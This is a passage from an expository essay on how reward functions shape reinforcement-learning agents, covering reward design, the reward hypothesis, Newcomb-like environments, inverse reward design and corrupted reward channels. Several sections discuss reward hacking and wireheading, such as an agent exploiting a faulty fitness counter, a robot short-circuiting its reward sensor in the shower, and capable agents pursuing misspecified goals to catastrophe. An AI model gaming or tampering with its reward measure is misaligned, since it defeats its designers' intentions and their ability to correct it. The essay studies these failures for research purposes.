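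A reward function can correct an agent's mistakes so thoroughly that it no longer resembles a statement of anything desirable. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, consider an agent that plans indefinitely far ahead with a wrong model $T$ of what follows each action. Suppose the designer would like it to give action $a$, after observation $o$, the score $C(o,a)$. The designer can bring this about by setting

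$$R(o,a)=C(o,a)-\gamma\sum_{o'}T(o'\mid o,a)\max_{a'}C(o',a').$$

When the agent plans with its wrong model, it adds back exactly the term that was subtracted, so the two cancel and the agent acts on $C$. The agent maximises expected reward by its own calculations, but nobody could infer the designer's wishes from $R$ without also knowing $T$.

### The reward hypothesis

In all these experiments the designer's objective was itself a number to maximise. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the conjecture that any goal can be expressed as maximising expected total reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's implicit assumptions.

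In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues worked out when the hypothesis is true. When the goals are the agent's own, which they call subjective, the reward must be computable from what the agent observes. A designer's goals, which they call objective, can depend on things the agent cannot observe. For example, if the trash robot wants a clean room, its reward can depend only on what its sensors register, whereas an owner who wants a clean room can look behind the sofa and base the reward on what is there.

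In both cases, the goal takes the form of preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward function can represent these preferences exactly if they satisfy five axioms, and have formalised the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. Four of the axioms are the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty:

- Completeness: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
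- Transitivity: preferences don't run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, concerns time. If the same step $t$ is added to the front of two histories, the strength of the preference between them must change by a factor $\gamma(t)$ that depends only on that step. When all five hold, the value $u$ of a history builds up one step at a time:

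$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Some ordinary goals fail these conditions. Suppose the owner wants the robot to put away as much trash as possible while breaking no more than one cup a day on average. A careful plan puts away 10 pieces a day and breaks one cup. A hasty plan puts away 20 and breaks two, so the owner prefers the careful plan. If a coin toss decides each morning whether the robot follows its plan or stays switched off, the careful plan averages 5 pieces and half a cup, while the hasty plan averages 10 pieces and one cup. The hasty plan now meets the limit and puts away more trash, so the owner prefers it. This reversal violates independence, so no reward function can represent the owner's goal.

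The theorem concerns what a reward function can represent. When the goal is a designer's, the reward function ranks policies by the designer's preferences, and that ranking is still correct even if the agent running the best policy wants something else.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward function to a sentence, which has a form and a meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. A reward function gets its meaning from the preferences it expresses, so two functions that express the same preferences mean the same thing.

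But reward functions that rank behaviours the same way can have different effects on a learner. In the hungry-thirsty experiment, subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, but reward functions that gave a positive number for being fed and 0 otherwise did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent's estimates all start near 0. If each hungry step gives a reward of $-0.01$, staying hungry forever is worth $-0.01/(1-0.99)=-1$, so untried actions look better than those the agent has tried, and it explores. Without negative rewards, it lacks this incentive to explore.

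### What Alice cannot tell Bob

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask what a designer can convey through reward, even to an ideal agent. The designer, Alice, has a task in mind, and the agent, Bob, will do whatever maximises the reward she sets. Abel and colleagues distinguish what the task is from how Alice should express it to Bob, and treat reward only as a means of expressing it. Alice might define her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths Bob might take.

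A Markov reward can depend on Bob's current state, his action and the state that follows, but not on his earlier history. For each of the three kinds of task, "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" proves that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is Bob's position. Alice would be happy for Bob to always go north, always go east, always go south or always go west, but no Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the others.

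In a smaller example of the problem, Bob presses a red or a blue button in each of two rooms, and he alternates between the rooms whichever button he presses. Alice wants him to press different colours in the two rooms and doesn't mind which goes where. Let $x_R$ and $x_B$ be the total discounted reward from always pressing red or blue in the first room, and $y_R$ and $y_B$ the same for the second. The two policies Alice likes are worth $x_R+y_B$ and $x_B+y_R$, and the two she dislikes are worth $x_R+y_R$ and $x_B+y_B$. Each pair adds up to the same total, so the policies she likes cannot both be worth more than the ones she dislikes.

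Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to a violation of temporal $\gamma$-indifference, because what Alice wants in one room depends on what Bob does in the other. Enlarging the state can solve the problem. If Bob's state on the grid includes the direction of his last move, Alice can reward him for repeating it.

Abel and colleagues found inexpressible tasks even when they drew sets of acceptable policies at random. They used small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no reward function that expressed them. The share of sets that a reward function could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. For any finite environment, an efficient algorithm can find a suitable reward function or report that none exists. However, Alice has to know which environment Bob will be in, because some tasks have a suitable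 reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

Abel and colleagues deliberately ignore how reward affects learning, whereas the optimal reward experiments depend on this effect. Alice's problem would remain even if Bob had unlimited time and computing power, because some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward function.

### Maximising reward as a motive and as a result

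"This agent maximises reward" can describe the agent's motive, if it seeks reward, or the result of its behaviour, if that behaviour earns as much reward as possible whatever the agent's goals. *Reward is enough*, an essay arguing that maximising reward could account for all the abilities we call intelligence, suggests understanding a squirrel's behaviour as maximising a reward such as satiation, but adds that such behaviour may often be consistent with the pursuit of separate goals. For example, a squirrel that simply wanted nuts could still behave in a way that maximises satiation.

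In the box experiment, both meanings apply to the same agent. It picks actions for the reward $r$ it expects, and its fitness $F$ is high because Singh and colleagues chose an $r$ that made it so. Its high fitness does not show that it was trying to be fit.

The distinction matters in practice when a measure is faulty, as many are. Sorg describes a simulated bicycle whose designers gave it a small bonus for travelling towards a goal. It rode in circles until they also penalised it for travelling away. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) cites a finding that even the most risk-averse of the published reward functions for self-driving cars would give an acceptable score to a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as drunk teenagers.

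Suppose the fitness counter in the box experiment had a fault and added a point whenever an agent opened an empty box. The search would favour reward functions that made agents open boxes and neglect to eat. These agents would score highly without trying to raise the count. If someone repaired the counter, their scores would fall, but they would keep opening boxes because their own reward functions had not changed. The designer would have to repeat the search with the repaired counter.

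An agent that wanted points on the counter would instead stop opening empty boxes and start eating once it learned of the repair. That makes it easier to correct in this respect, but it would still have a reason to look for another fault, or to create one if it could. Repairing the measure and training again deals with the first kind of agent, provided that training can undo what the faulty measure favoured. With the second kind, the designer also has to protect the measure from the agent.

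The danger from a faulty measure also depends on how capable the agent is. An untrained robot falls over, whereas a superintelligent one could rearrange the world to achieve a badly specified goal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model a designer whose true preferences are too complex to write down, so the agent maximises an approximation of them. They prove that, under certain conditions, almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about those preferences. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions.

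This result limits what one can conclude from Sorg's, which assumes that designers know their own preferences and have expressed them correctly. Under that assumption, an unlimited agent should have the designer's own reward. Marklund and colleagues drop the assumption and find that limiting the agent by the right amount can both avert catastrophe and produce valuable outcomes.

The model applies most directly to an agent motivated to get a high score, because such an agent works out what would maximise the approximate objective in the environment it actually faces. An agent that scores highly only as a result of past training need not look for new ways to raise its score in an unfamiliar situation. It may still be dangerous there if it is just as capable of pursuing whatever goal training gave it.

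## Rewards that depend on what the agent would do

In the experiments so far, every reward depended on what the agent did or experienced. A reward can also depend on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. Two agents can then behave identically and still receive different rewards.

### Scoring an agent across all environments

Legg and Hutter, whose definition of intelligence makes reward the agent's goal, turned that definition into a single score for any agent. They set it out in full in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

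$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, which they define only as a rule that gives a probability for each action after each possible history. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and that never give more than 1 in total reward. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, so simple environments count for more. AIXI also gives simple environments more weight, and it gets the highest possible score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment.

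The chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, since it plays one complicated game superbly and can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter expect it to score lower than a program that keeps a table of which action has led to the best rewards after each observation.

The formula scores the agent's whole design, including how it would do in environments it will never enter, and places no limits on how the agent works internally. An agent that earned high rewards without caring about them would get the same score as one that earned them because it wanted them. But within each environment, the reward can depend only on what has actually happened. Two agents that act alike in every history they could reach therefore get the same score, even if they would act differently in histories they could not reach.

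### The tempting button

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, remove this restriction. An ordinary environment is a function $\mu(h)$ that takes the history $h$ and returns the next observation and reward. An extended environment is a function $\mu(\pi,h)$ that also takes the agent as input, so it can run a copy of the agent on some other history and base the reward on the result.

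They compare this to an obstacle course. In an ordinary course, spikes might appear if you step on a button. In an extended course, spikes appear if you would have stepped on a button had there been one. Rewinding an ordinary course to try a different path would not have the same effect, because the agent would remember the first attempt.

In one of their examples, the agent sees a button on 25% of turns, at random. The rewards are:

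| Is there a button? | What the agent does, or would do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pushes it | +1 |
| Yes | Doesn't push it | −1 |
| No | Would push it if there were one | −1 |
| No | Would not push it if there were one | +1 |

When there is no button, the agent's actual action makes no difference. When there is one, pushing it earns 1 instead of −1 and has no later cost. Yet an agent that always pushes averages

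$$0.25\times 1+0.75\times(-1)=-0.5$$

per turn, while an agent that never pushes averages

$$0.25\times(-1)+0.75\times 1=+0.5.$$

An agent that pushes with probability $p$ gets an average reward of $0.5-p$. Every push is rewarded, but the more likely the agent is to push, the lower its average reward.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms in this environment, five times each, for 100,000 steps per run. DQN is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table of estimates, while A2C and PPO adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The last column gives an estimate, based on the formula above, of how often each agent was disposed to push.

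| Algorithm | Average reward per turn | Estimated tendency to push |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | nearly 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four did worse than an agent that tossed a coin whenever it saw a button, which would have averaged 0. This is because each algorithm strengthens the actions that bring more reward than the alternatives in the same situation. When there is a button, pushing it always brings 2 more than not pushing. When there isn't, the penalty for being disposed to push is the same whatever the agent does, so it never weakens that disposition.

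Although engineers designed them to increase reward, three of the algorithms reduced it almost to the minimum. This counts against a fallback version of the objective reading, in which the learning system as a whole maximises reward even if the trained policy doesn't. The system favours whichever action brings the most reward at the time, and in this environment that produces a policy that earns very little.

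### Rewards for ignoring rewards

In another of their environments, the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it acts as it would have if all its past rewards had been 0, and −1 otherwise. To check this, the environment trains a copy of the agent on the same observations and actions, but with every reward set to 0. After each turn, it compares the agent's action with the one the copy would take.

An agent that always takes the same action earns the maximum reward of 1 every turn, even if it has no information about rewards. It would do badly on Legg and Hutter's measure. Alexander and colleagues cite a proof that any agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0 on that measure if the model of computation that determines the weights is unbiased in a certain sense.

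It is less clear how an agent that wants reward should behave. It could guess the rule and decide to ignore its rewards as long as they fit the guess. Alexander and colleagues express the paradox as "I ignore rewards because I'm rewarded for doing so." The plan may fail because the copy has received only zeros, which don't fit the guess. The copy may therefore never adopt the plan, and its actions may then differ from the original's.

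To be sure of the full reward, the agent needs a rule that gives the same actions whatever rewards it has received. If it knows how the environment works before it starts, it can choose such a rule, for example "always go left", and keep to it. It chose the rule to get reward, but from then on it acts exactly like an agent with no interest in reward. An experimenter who changed its rewards midway would see no change in its behavior.

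"Ignoring rewards" can also mean several things. A variant in the first version of Alexander and colleagues' paper compares the agent's behavior with what it would have done by that turn if it had lived in a world without rewards from the beginning. The copy in that world makes its own choices throughout and may end up with a quite different history from the agent's.

### Identical behaviour, different rewards

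Alexander and colleagues prove that two agents can behave identically and still receive different rewards. In a concrete version of their construction, an agent presses either a red or a blue button on each turn. Ann always presses red. Ben also presses red, except that if he had received no reward, pressed blue, and again received no reward, he would press blue a second time. Ben never presses blue in the first place, so this exception never applies, and he and Ann behave identically in every environment.

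Before the first turn, the environment runs a copy of the agent on the history in which the agent has just pressed blue. If the copy presses red next, the environment immediately gives the agent a reward of 1. Otherwise it gives 0. All later rewards are 0 in either case. Ann receives 1 and Ben receives 0. Each receives this reward before acting, so it can only be a score for how the agent is designed.

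The same paper describes the reality check, a change to an agent's design that takes advantage of such cases. Before acting, the modified agent checks that it would have taken every action recorded in its history. If so, it acts as the original agent would; otherwise, it repeats its first action forever. A deterministic agent's real history always passes, so the change has no effect in ordinary environments and alters only the behavior of copies that someone runs on impossible histories.

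This can help an agent in the environment that rewards ignoring rewards. A Q-learner's choices, for example, depend on its past rewards, so it eventually takes an action that it would not have taken after a history of zeros. A copy with the reality check finds this action in its history and freezes. From then on, the environment gives a reward of 1 for repeating the first action and −1 for anything else, which a Q-learner can easily learn.

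Alexander and colleagues tested the change on 25 extended environments, again with 100,000 steps and five repetitions. They also ran each environment with its rewards reversed, so that an agent that ignored its surroundings would score 0 overall.

| Agent | Original score | Score with reality check |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO | 0.07 | 0.33 |
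| Simple rule | 0.76 | 0.71 |

All four learning algorithms improved, PPO by far the most. The simple rule takes the first action that has never led to a punishment after the current observation. It beat all four algorithms without the change and did slightly worse with it. Its success suggests that the environments were too easy to measure self-reflection well, and Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the environments for theoretical interest.

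They later made the task harder by combining it with CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The agent in effect had two joysticks that differed only in colour, and it lost reward whenever it used a different joystick than it would have used if all its past rewards had been 0. In ten runs of 10,000 episodes each, the reality check substantially improved both DQN and PPO.

The reality check cannot help with the tempting button, because that environment changes only the copy's latest observation. The past actions in the copy's history are all ones it would have taken, so it never freezes. One could also design environments that punish agents for freezing. Alexander and colleagues consider these contrived, but concede that whether the reality check raises an agent's average score over all extended environments depends on how one weights the environments.

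### Newcomb's problem

The tempting button resembles Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. One box contains a small sum of money. A second, opaque box contains a large sum if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take both. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives the argument for each choice. If you take only the opaque box, the predictor probably foresaw this and filled it. But the predictor has already acted, so taking both boxes gets you the small sum as well, whatever the opaque box contains. Pushing the button is like taking both boxes, because each push earns more reward than not pushing, but an agent disposed to push gets less reward overall.

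Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, turned the puzzle into a learning problem. The predictor knows the probability $p$ with which the agent takes one box, but not what it will do on a given occasion. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability $p$. Taking one box pays 10 if it is full and 0 if not, while taking both pays 15 or 5. The expected rewards are

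$$\text{one box: }10p \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: }5+10p.$$

Taking both is always worth 5 more. But the policy as a whole earns

$$p\cdot 10p+(1-p)(5+10p)=5+5p,$$

which rises from 5 for an agent that always takes both to 10 for one that always takes a single box.

Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner explores enough and settles on a policy, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that each action it takes is the best available given that the agent has that policy. Here the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. Suppose the learner starts out nearly always taking one box and getting a reward of about 10. When it tries taking both, it gets about 15, so it does this more often. The predictor then fills the box less often and both actions yield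 less, but taking both still yields 5 more than taking one, so the learner ends up always taking both and getting 5.

Alexander and colleagues also programmed a version of Newcomb's problem, and in theirs standard learners quickly learned to take one box. The result differs because their predictor predicted even the agent's experiments. It was a copy of the agent with the same training, set up to make the same random choices. The agent therefore always received \$1,000,000 after taking one box and \$1,000 after taking both. Bell and colleagues point out that when a predictor predicts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, the puzzle becomes an ordinary learning problem.

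They think the harder kind of problem is common outside puzzles, and give the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a trial has a car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random, and other drivers don't know which. Careful driving might well have better results. But once many self-driving cars are on the road and people know they are always careful, other drivers may cut in front of them more often, which makes their journeys longer and removes some of the safety benefit. The trial measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, not the effect of being known to drive carefully.

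### Choosing acts and choosing policies

Despite these results, seeking reward need not be self-defeating, because an agent can choose a whole policy instead of choosing one act at a time. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that goes through a list of candidate policies, works out the reward it could expect from each, and adopts the best.

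In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the other box holds 1. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, always taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average and always taking both earns $1+10(1-\alpha)$. Taking one box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55. In simulations, the agent took one box whenever the predictor was more accurate than that, and earned as much as any policy could. The experiment shows that an agent can one-box just by comparing expected rewards. It doesn't show that an agent could learn to do this, because this one knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start.

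The same reasoning applies to the tempting button. A reward-seeker that knew the rules and chose among policies would never push, accepting −1 each time it saw a button in order to earn 1 on the other three-quarters of turns. Such an agent could also collect the payment that Ann received. Its copy would press red even after the impossible history, because agents that do so get paid.

Knowing that reward is an agent's objective therefore doesn't tell us how it will act, because it might maximise reward over acts or over policies. Oesterheld (2019) finds a further complication when an agent wants the highest score from an overseer who scores each action by the results he expects from it. The agent's choice then depends on both its own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to work out those expected results. Suppose that the overseer in Newcomb's problem cannot see into the opaque box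 and reasons that taking both boxes always adds the small sum. He will give taking both the higher score, so an agent that wants a high score has a reason to take both, even if it would take one box when playing for the money.

This also complicates the test with the trash robot and its button. A robot that knowingly leaves the button alone might be refusing because it expects to earn more reward by being the kind of robot that refuses. To find out, testers could stop rewarding it for what it would do and tell it so. A reward-seeker that believed them would start pushing the button, while a robot that didn't care about reward would have no new reason to. A reward-seeker that didn't believe them might keep refusing.

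## Reward as evidence about what is worth pursuing

A robot might also leave the reward button alone because it uses reward only to find out what is worth doing and doesn't want the reward itself. Similarly, a person who wants a warm house checks the thermometer but doesn't hold a match to it. Unlike an observation-utility agent, which has its utility function from the start, such an agent is unsure what to aim at and learns about it from reward.

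### Inferring what the designer meant

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats even a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wants. In one example, a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The designer tests it on dirt and grass but never thinks of lava, so the reward function doesn't penalize lava. A robot that takes the function literally will drive into lava if that is the shortest way.

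In the optimal reward experiments, a reward that differed from the designer's objective made up for the agent's limits. Here the two differ because of the designer's limits. The robot assumes that the designer chose a function that works well in the places she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\ \propto\ \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi)\mid\tilde r\,]\big)$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the function the designer wrote, $r^*$ is what she really wants, and $\xi$ is the path the robot takes in the training environment when it follows $\tilde r$. A larger $\beta$ means the designer makes fewer mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible $r^*$.

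Suppose the training environment has one route over dirt and one over grass. The designer can write "avoid grass" or "avoid dirt", and the robot then takes the other route. With $\beta=1$ and three equally likely hypotheses about what she wants, she writes "avoid grass".

| What the designer wants | Value of dirt route | Value of grass route | Chance she writes "avoid grass" | Probability afterwards |
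|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid grass; lava is harmless | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Avoid grass; lava costs 4 | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Avoid dirt; lava is harmless | −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The 0.88 is $e^0/(e^0+e^{-2})$. The reward she wrote is good evidence about grass, but it can't distinguish the top two rows, because both lead to the same behaviour in training, where there was no lava. The robot should therefore not conclude that lava is harmless just because she gave it no penalty.

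Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. If a shortcut across it saves time worth 3, the average gain is $3-0.47\times4$, or about 1.1. A robot that maximises expected value therefore takes the shortcut. To prevent this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the robot plan for the worst case among reward functions sampled from its beliefs. Here the worst case is $3-4$, a loss of 1, so the robot goes around.

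Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the easier version, the robot had a sensor reading for lava. In a harder one, it had only 50 noisy measurements of each square, and the simulated designer fitted a reward function to 1,000 samples of the familiar terrain. In both versions, the robot using the method entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. Both robots did worse when the designer based the reward on a classifier that could identify only dirt, grass and target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as target, which misled the literal robot. Inference became harder for the robot using the method, because it had to interpret behaviour planned from the classifier's labels rather than from the raw measurements.

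The designers were simulated, not human, and they made a simple kind of mistake. The method also needs the robot's hypotheses to include something close to the true reward. Even then, a robot that plans for the worst case will avoid unfamiliar things whether they are harmful, like lava, or valuable, like a pot of gold.

### When the rewards themselves may be wrong

Most agents receive rewards one at a time, without seeing the reward function itself, and some of these rewards may be false. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) give the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. They distinguish between the observed reward and the true reward in each state, and judge the agent by the true reward.

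If the corruption can take any form, no agent can be sure of doing well. Suppose each state $s$ in one world has a true reward $R(s)$ between 0 and 1. In a second world, the true reward is $1-R(s)$, but a faulty sensor makes every reading the same as in the first. The agent acts identically in both worlds, so its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, and doing better in one means doing worse in the other. The robot could avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but it can't tell whether the reward reading for the cakes is the false one.

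Everitt and colleagues then limit the corruption to a few states, and compare an agent that maximises observed reward with one that treats it as evidence and maximises expected true reward. The second agent can do just as badly. Suppose there are ten places, with readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two readings are false. After visiting them all, the agent will probably settle where the reading is 1. But its data also fit a world in which that place is really worth 0.1 and the place with a reading of 0.1 is really worth 1. In that world, the agent gets 0.9 less than it could have on every step from then on.

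This is a worst-case result, and in many worlds the place with the highest reading will be the best one. But the result still shows that treating reward as evidence is, as Everitt and colleagues put it, "no magic bullet". The agent has only one reading for each place, taken in that place, so it has nothing to check the reading against.

An agent can do better if it can learn about a place while it is somewhere else. Suppose a robot knows that its sensor is faulty in at most one of two rooms. It reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Either reading could be false, so three possibilities remain: the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1, both are worth 0, or both are worth 1. Suppose it can also get a report in each room about the other, for instance by asking someone. If it gets 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower in both rooms, any other answer would require faults in both, so the robot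 knows the truth.

More generally, when up to $q$ places give false reports, the agent can learn the true reward of every place if it gets reports on each from more than $2q$ places, because most of those reports will be correct. One place known to be reliable is also enough, such as a laboratory where a supervisor carefully rates situations the robot has met elsewhere.

Without such checks, an agent can do better by maximising less. Everitt and colleagues tested an agent that explores a small grid and then picks at random among the squares with high reward readings. One square had a reading of 1 but a true reward of 0, and four others had accurate readings of 0.9. Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the square with the false reading and averaged a true reward of 0.009, while the best version of the random-choice agent averaged 0.77. When the grid had only one good square, that version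 averaged 0.05.

### The puzzle of reward in people and animals

A robot's rewards can be evidence of what its designer wants. People have reward signals too, but no designer whose wishes those signals could reflect. In the talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, De Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what the reward function corresponds to in people, and argues that the usual answers fail because we expect reward to do two jobs.

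One job is to update our estimates of how good things are. In temporal-difference learning, the standard model of this process, the agent compares what it expected with what it got:

$$\delta=[\,r+V(s')\,]-V(s)$$

A mouse hears a sound and then gets cheese, which gives a reward $r$ of 1. If the mouse expected no reward when it heard the sound and expects no more after the cheese, the prediction error $\delta$ is 1, and the mouse raises its estimate $V$ of the sound's value by 1. The next time it hears the sound, it already expects the cheese. For reward to drive this learning in an animal, it has to be something simple that the body can produce without being taught.

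Reward's other role is to be the agent's ultimate goal. But people try to prove theorems and raise happy children, and neither goal looks like obtaining a simple innate signal.

### Nativism and the experience machine

Nativism identifies reward with the signals that food, sex, injury and the like innately trigger. This view fits the learning model well. But if these signals are all we ultimately want, then science and love are only ways of getting more of them.

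In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada describes a process that could help the nativist. A child innately enjoys displays of athleticism and the company of his father and friends. As he watches football with them, he becomes attached to the Detroit Lions, and the team itself then becomes a source of reward signals. He no longer supports the team for the sake of company, even though his attachment grew from innate responses.

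This reply doesn't deal with wireheading. If the signal is what we want, the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. De Font-Reaulx points out that we regard such behaviour, like compulsively scrolling through bad news, as a problem and can resist it when we reflect.

Philosophers have long debated a similar claim, psychological hedonism, which holds that people ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick proposed a well-known test of it, a hypothetical machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Someone who wanted only the experiences would have no reason to refuse the machine. If you refuse because you want to actually write the novel, you want the cause of the experience as well as the experience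 itself.

People could also refuse because they doubt the machine would work or don't want to abandon their families. A hedonist might add that the thought of life in the machine is unpleasant, and that people choose whichever plan feels best to think about now. This explains the refusal, but the hedonist can then no longer claim that people aim at the most pleasure over their lives. A person who chooses this way is closer to an observation-utility agent, which judges futures by its present standard, than to a reward-maximiser.

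It is also unclear whether life in the machine would be rich in reward. *AI Alignment and Human Reward* points out that it would be if pleasure is reward, but not necessarily if pleasure is only a signal of reward.

Animal experiments don't settle whether animals want the reward signal or the thing that causes it. Hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no food value, but they may not be able to tell it from sugar. A fair test needs subjects who know the difference, such as people who choose diet drinks for the taste. They seem to want the sweetness itself, at least on that occasion. This is evidence against the view that people never pursue a signal for its own sake, but it falls well short of establishing hedonism, because people could want other things too.

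### Reward as progress towards a goal

The goal-based view starts from what people want. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, observe that nothing in nature hands out points as a video game does. An animal gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out their value for itself. They propose that the brain represents a desired state, compares it with the current one, and counts any reduction in the distance as reward:

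$$R_{t+1}=\delta_t-\delta_{t+1}$$

In this formula $\delta_t$ is the distance from the goal at time $t$, not a prediction error. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 4 short of food, so its distance is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. A unit of food would reduce the distance to 4.24, a reward of 0.76. A unit of water would reduce it to 4.47, a reward of 0.53. The animal eats first because it needs food more, and once it has enough of both, neither is rewarding. A fixed reward for food could produce this pattern only if the animal's hunger were part of the state, as it was in the hungry-thirsty experiment.

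Juechems and Summerfield extend the idea to goals such as wealth and professional status. If a student decides to become a lawyer, passing an exam becomes rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal. They cite a finding that taxi drivers tend to stop work once they have earned a set amount, even on days when fares are plentiful.

It is difficult to explain where the student's goal came from. Evolution could have set the desired level of water, but not the desire to be a lawyer. If she chose law because she expected it to be rewarding, and reward is progress towards goals, the explanation is circular. Juechems and Summerfield recognise this problem and suggest that people derive complex goals from simpler ones or pick them up from friends and advertising, but concede that "we do not know how goals are computed". De Font-Reaulx makes the same objection in terms of learning. If people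 learn their goals, that learning needs an existing standard of success, which goals were supposed to provide.

### Evidentialism and its condition for learning

De Font-Reaulx's solution is to distinguish reward signals, which update our estimates, from the quantity we are trying to get, which he calls basic value. The signals are evidence about basic value, much as signals from the retina are evidence of how far away an object is and change an estimate that is about the object, not about the signals.

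This explains why we can change what we want without receiving any reward. Someone who wants a doughnut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less. The essay *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* gives a longer example. A man tries escamoles, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. He then learns that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers his opinion of them. Later he decides that he would feel disgust at any insect in his mouth, whatever his values. His disgust is therefore poor evidence against escamoles, and he partly restores his earlier opinion.

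An agent doesn't need to reason like this to learn basic value from its signals. It can use the ordinary temporal-difference rule if the signal $o$ is correct on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,o_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}\big]=u_{\theta^*}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The right-hand side is the basic value of a single step, which depends on an unknown parameter $\theta^*$. If the condition holds, the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state, and it visits every state often enough, then the errors average out and its estimates converge on the true long-run values.

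The signal has to be correct on average in every situation, not just overall. Suppose an apple has a basic value of 2, and eating one produces a signal of 1 or 3 with equal probability. After enough apples, the agent's estimate of that value settles at 2. De Font-Reaulx gives the case of an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal tracks sugar. To put numbers on this case, suppose a sugary drink has a basic value of −1 and always produces a signal of 3. The agent's estimate then settles at 3, so it prefers the drink to the apple, and further drinks don't correct the estimate. If the signal for vegetables were 4 too low, the two errors could cancel in the overall average, but the agent's diet would get worse.

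An agent that reasons about its evidence can correct this if it knows the drink's signal is 4 too high. But it has to learn that from a source other than the signal, such as a doctor.

### Would such an agent wirehead?

De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational agent of this kind would not wirehead, because doing so would mean deliberately producing misleading evidence about its own goal. We can discount an optical illusion once we know it is one, and the agent could do the same with reward from a button.

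The argument works if the agent knows that the reward is misleading. The trash robot gets a reward of 1 for each piece of trash and 10 for pressing the button. If it is certain that the 10 is false, the button is worth nothing to it. But if it gives a probability $q$ to the button really being worth 10, perhaps because its owner wants it pressed, it will press the button rather than pick up a piece of trash whenever $10q>1$. The larger the false reward, the more certain the robot has to be that it is false before it will ignore the button. Here, a robot that is 85% sure still presses, because $0.15\times10=1.5$.

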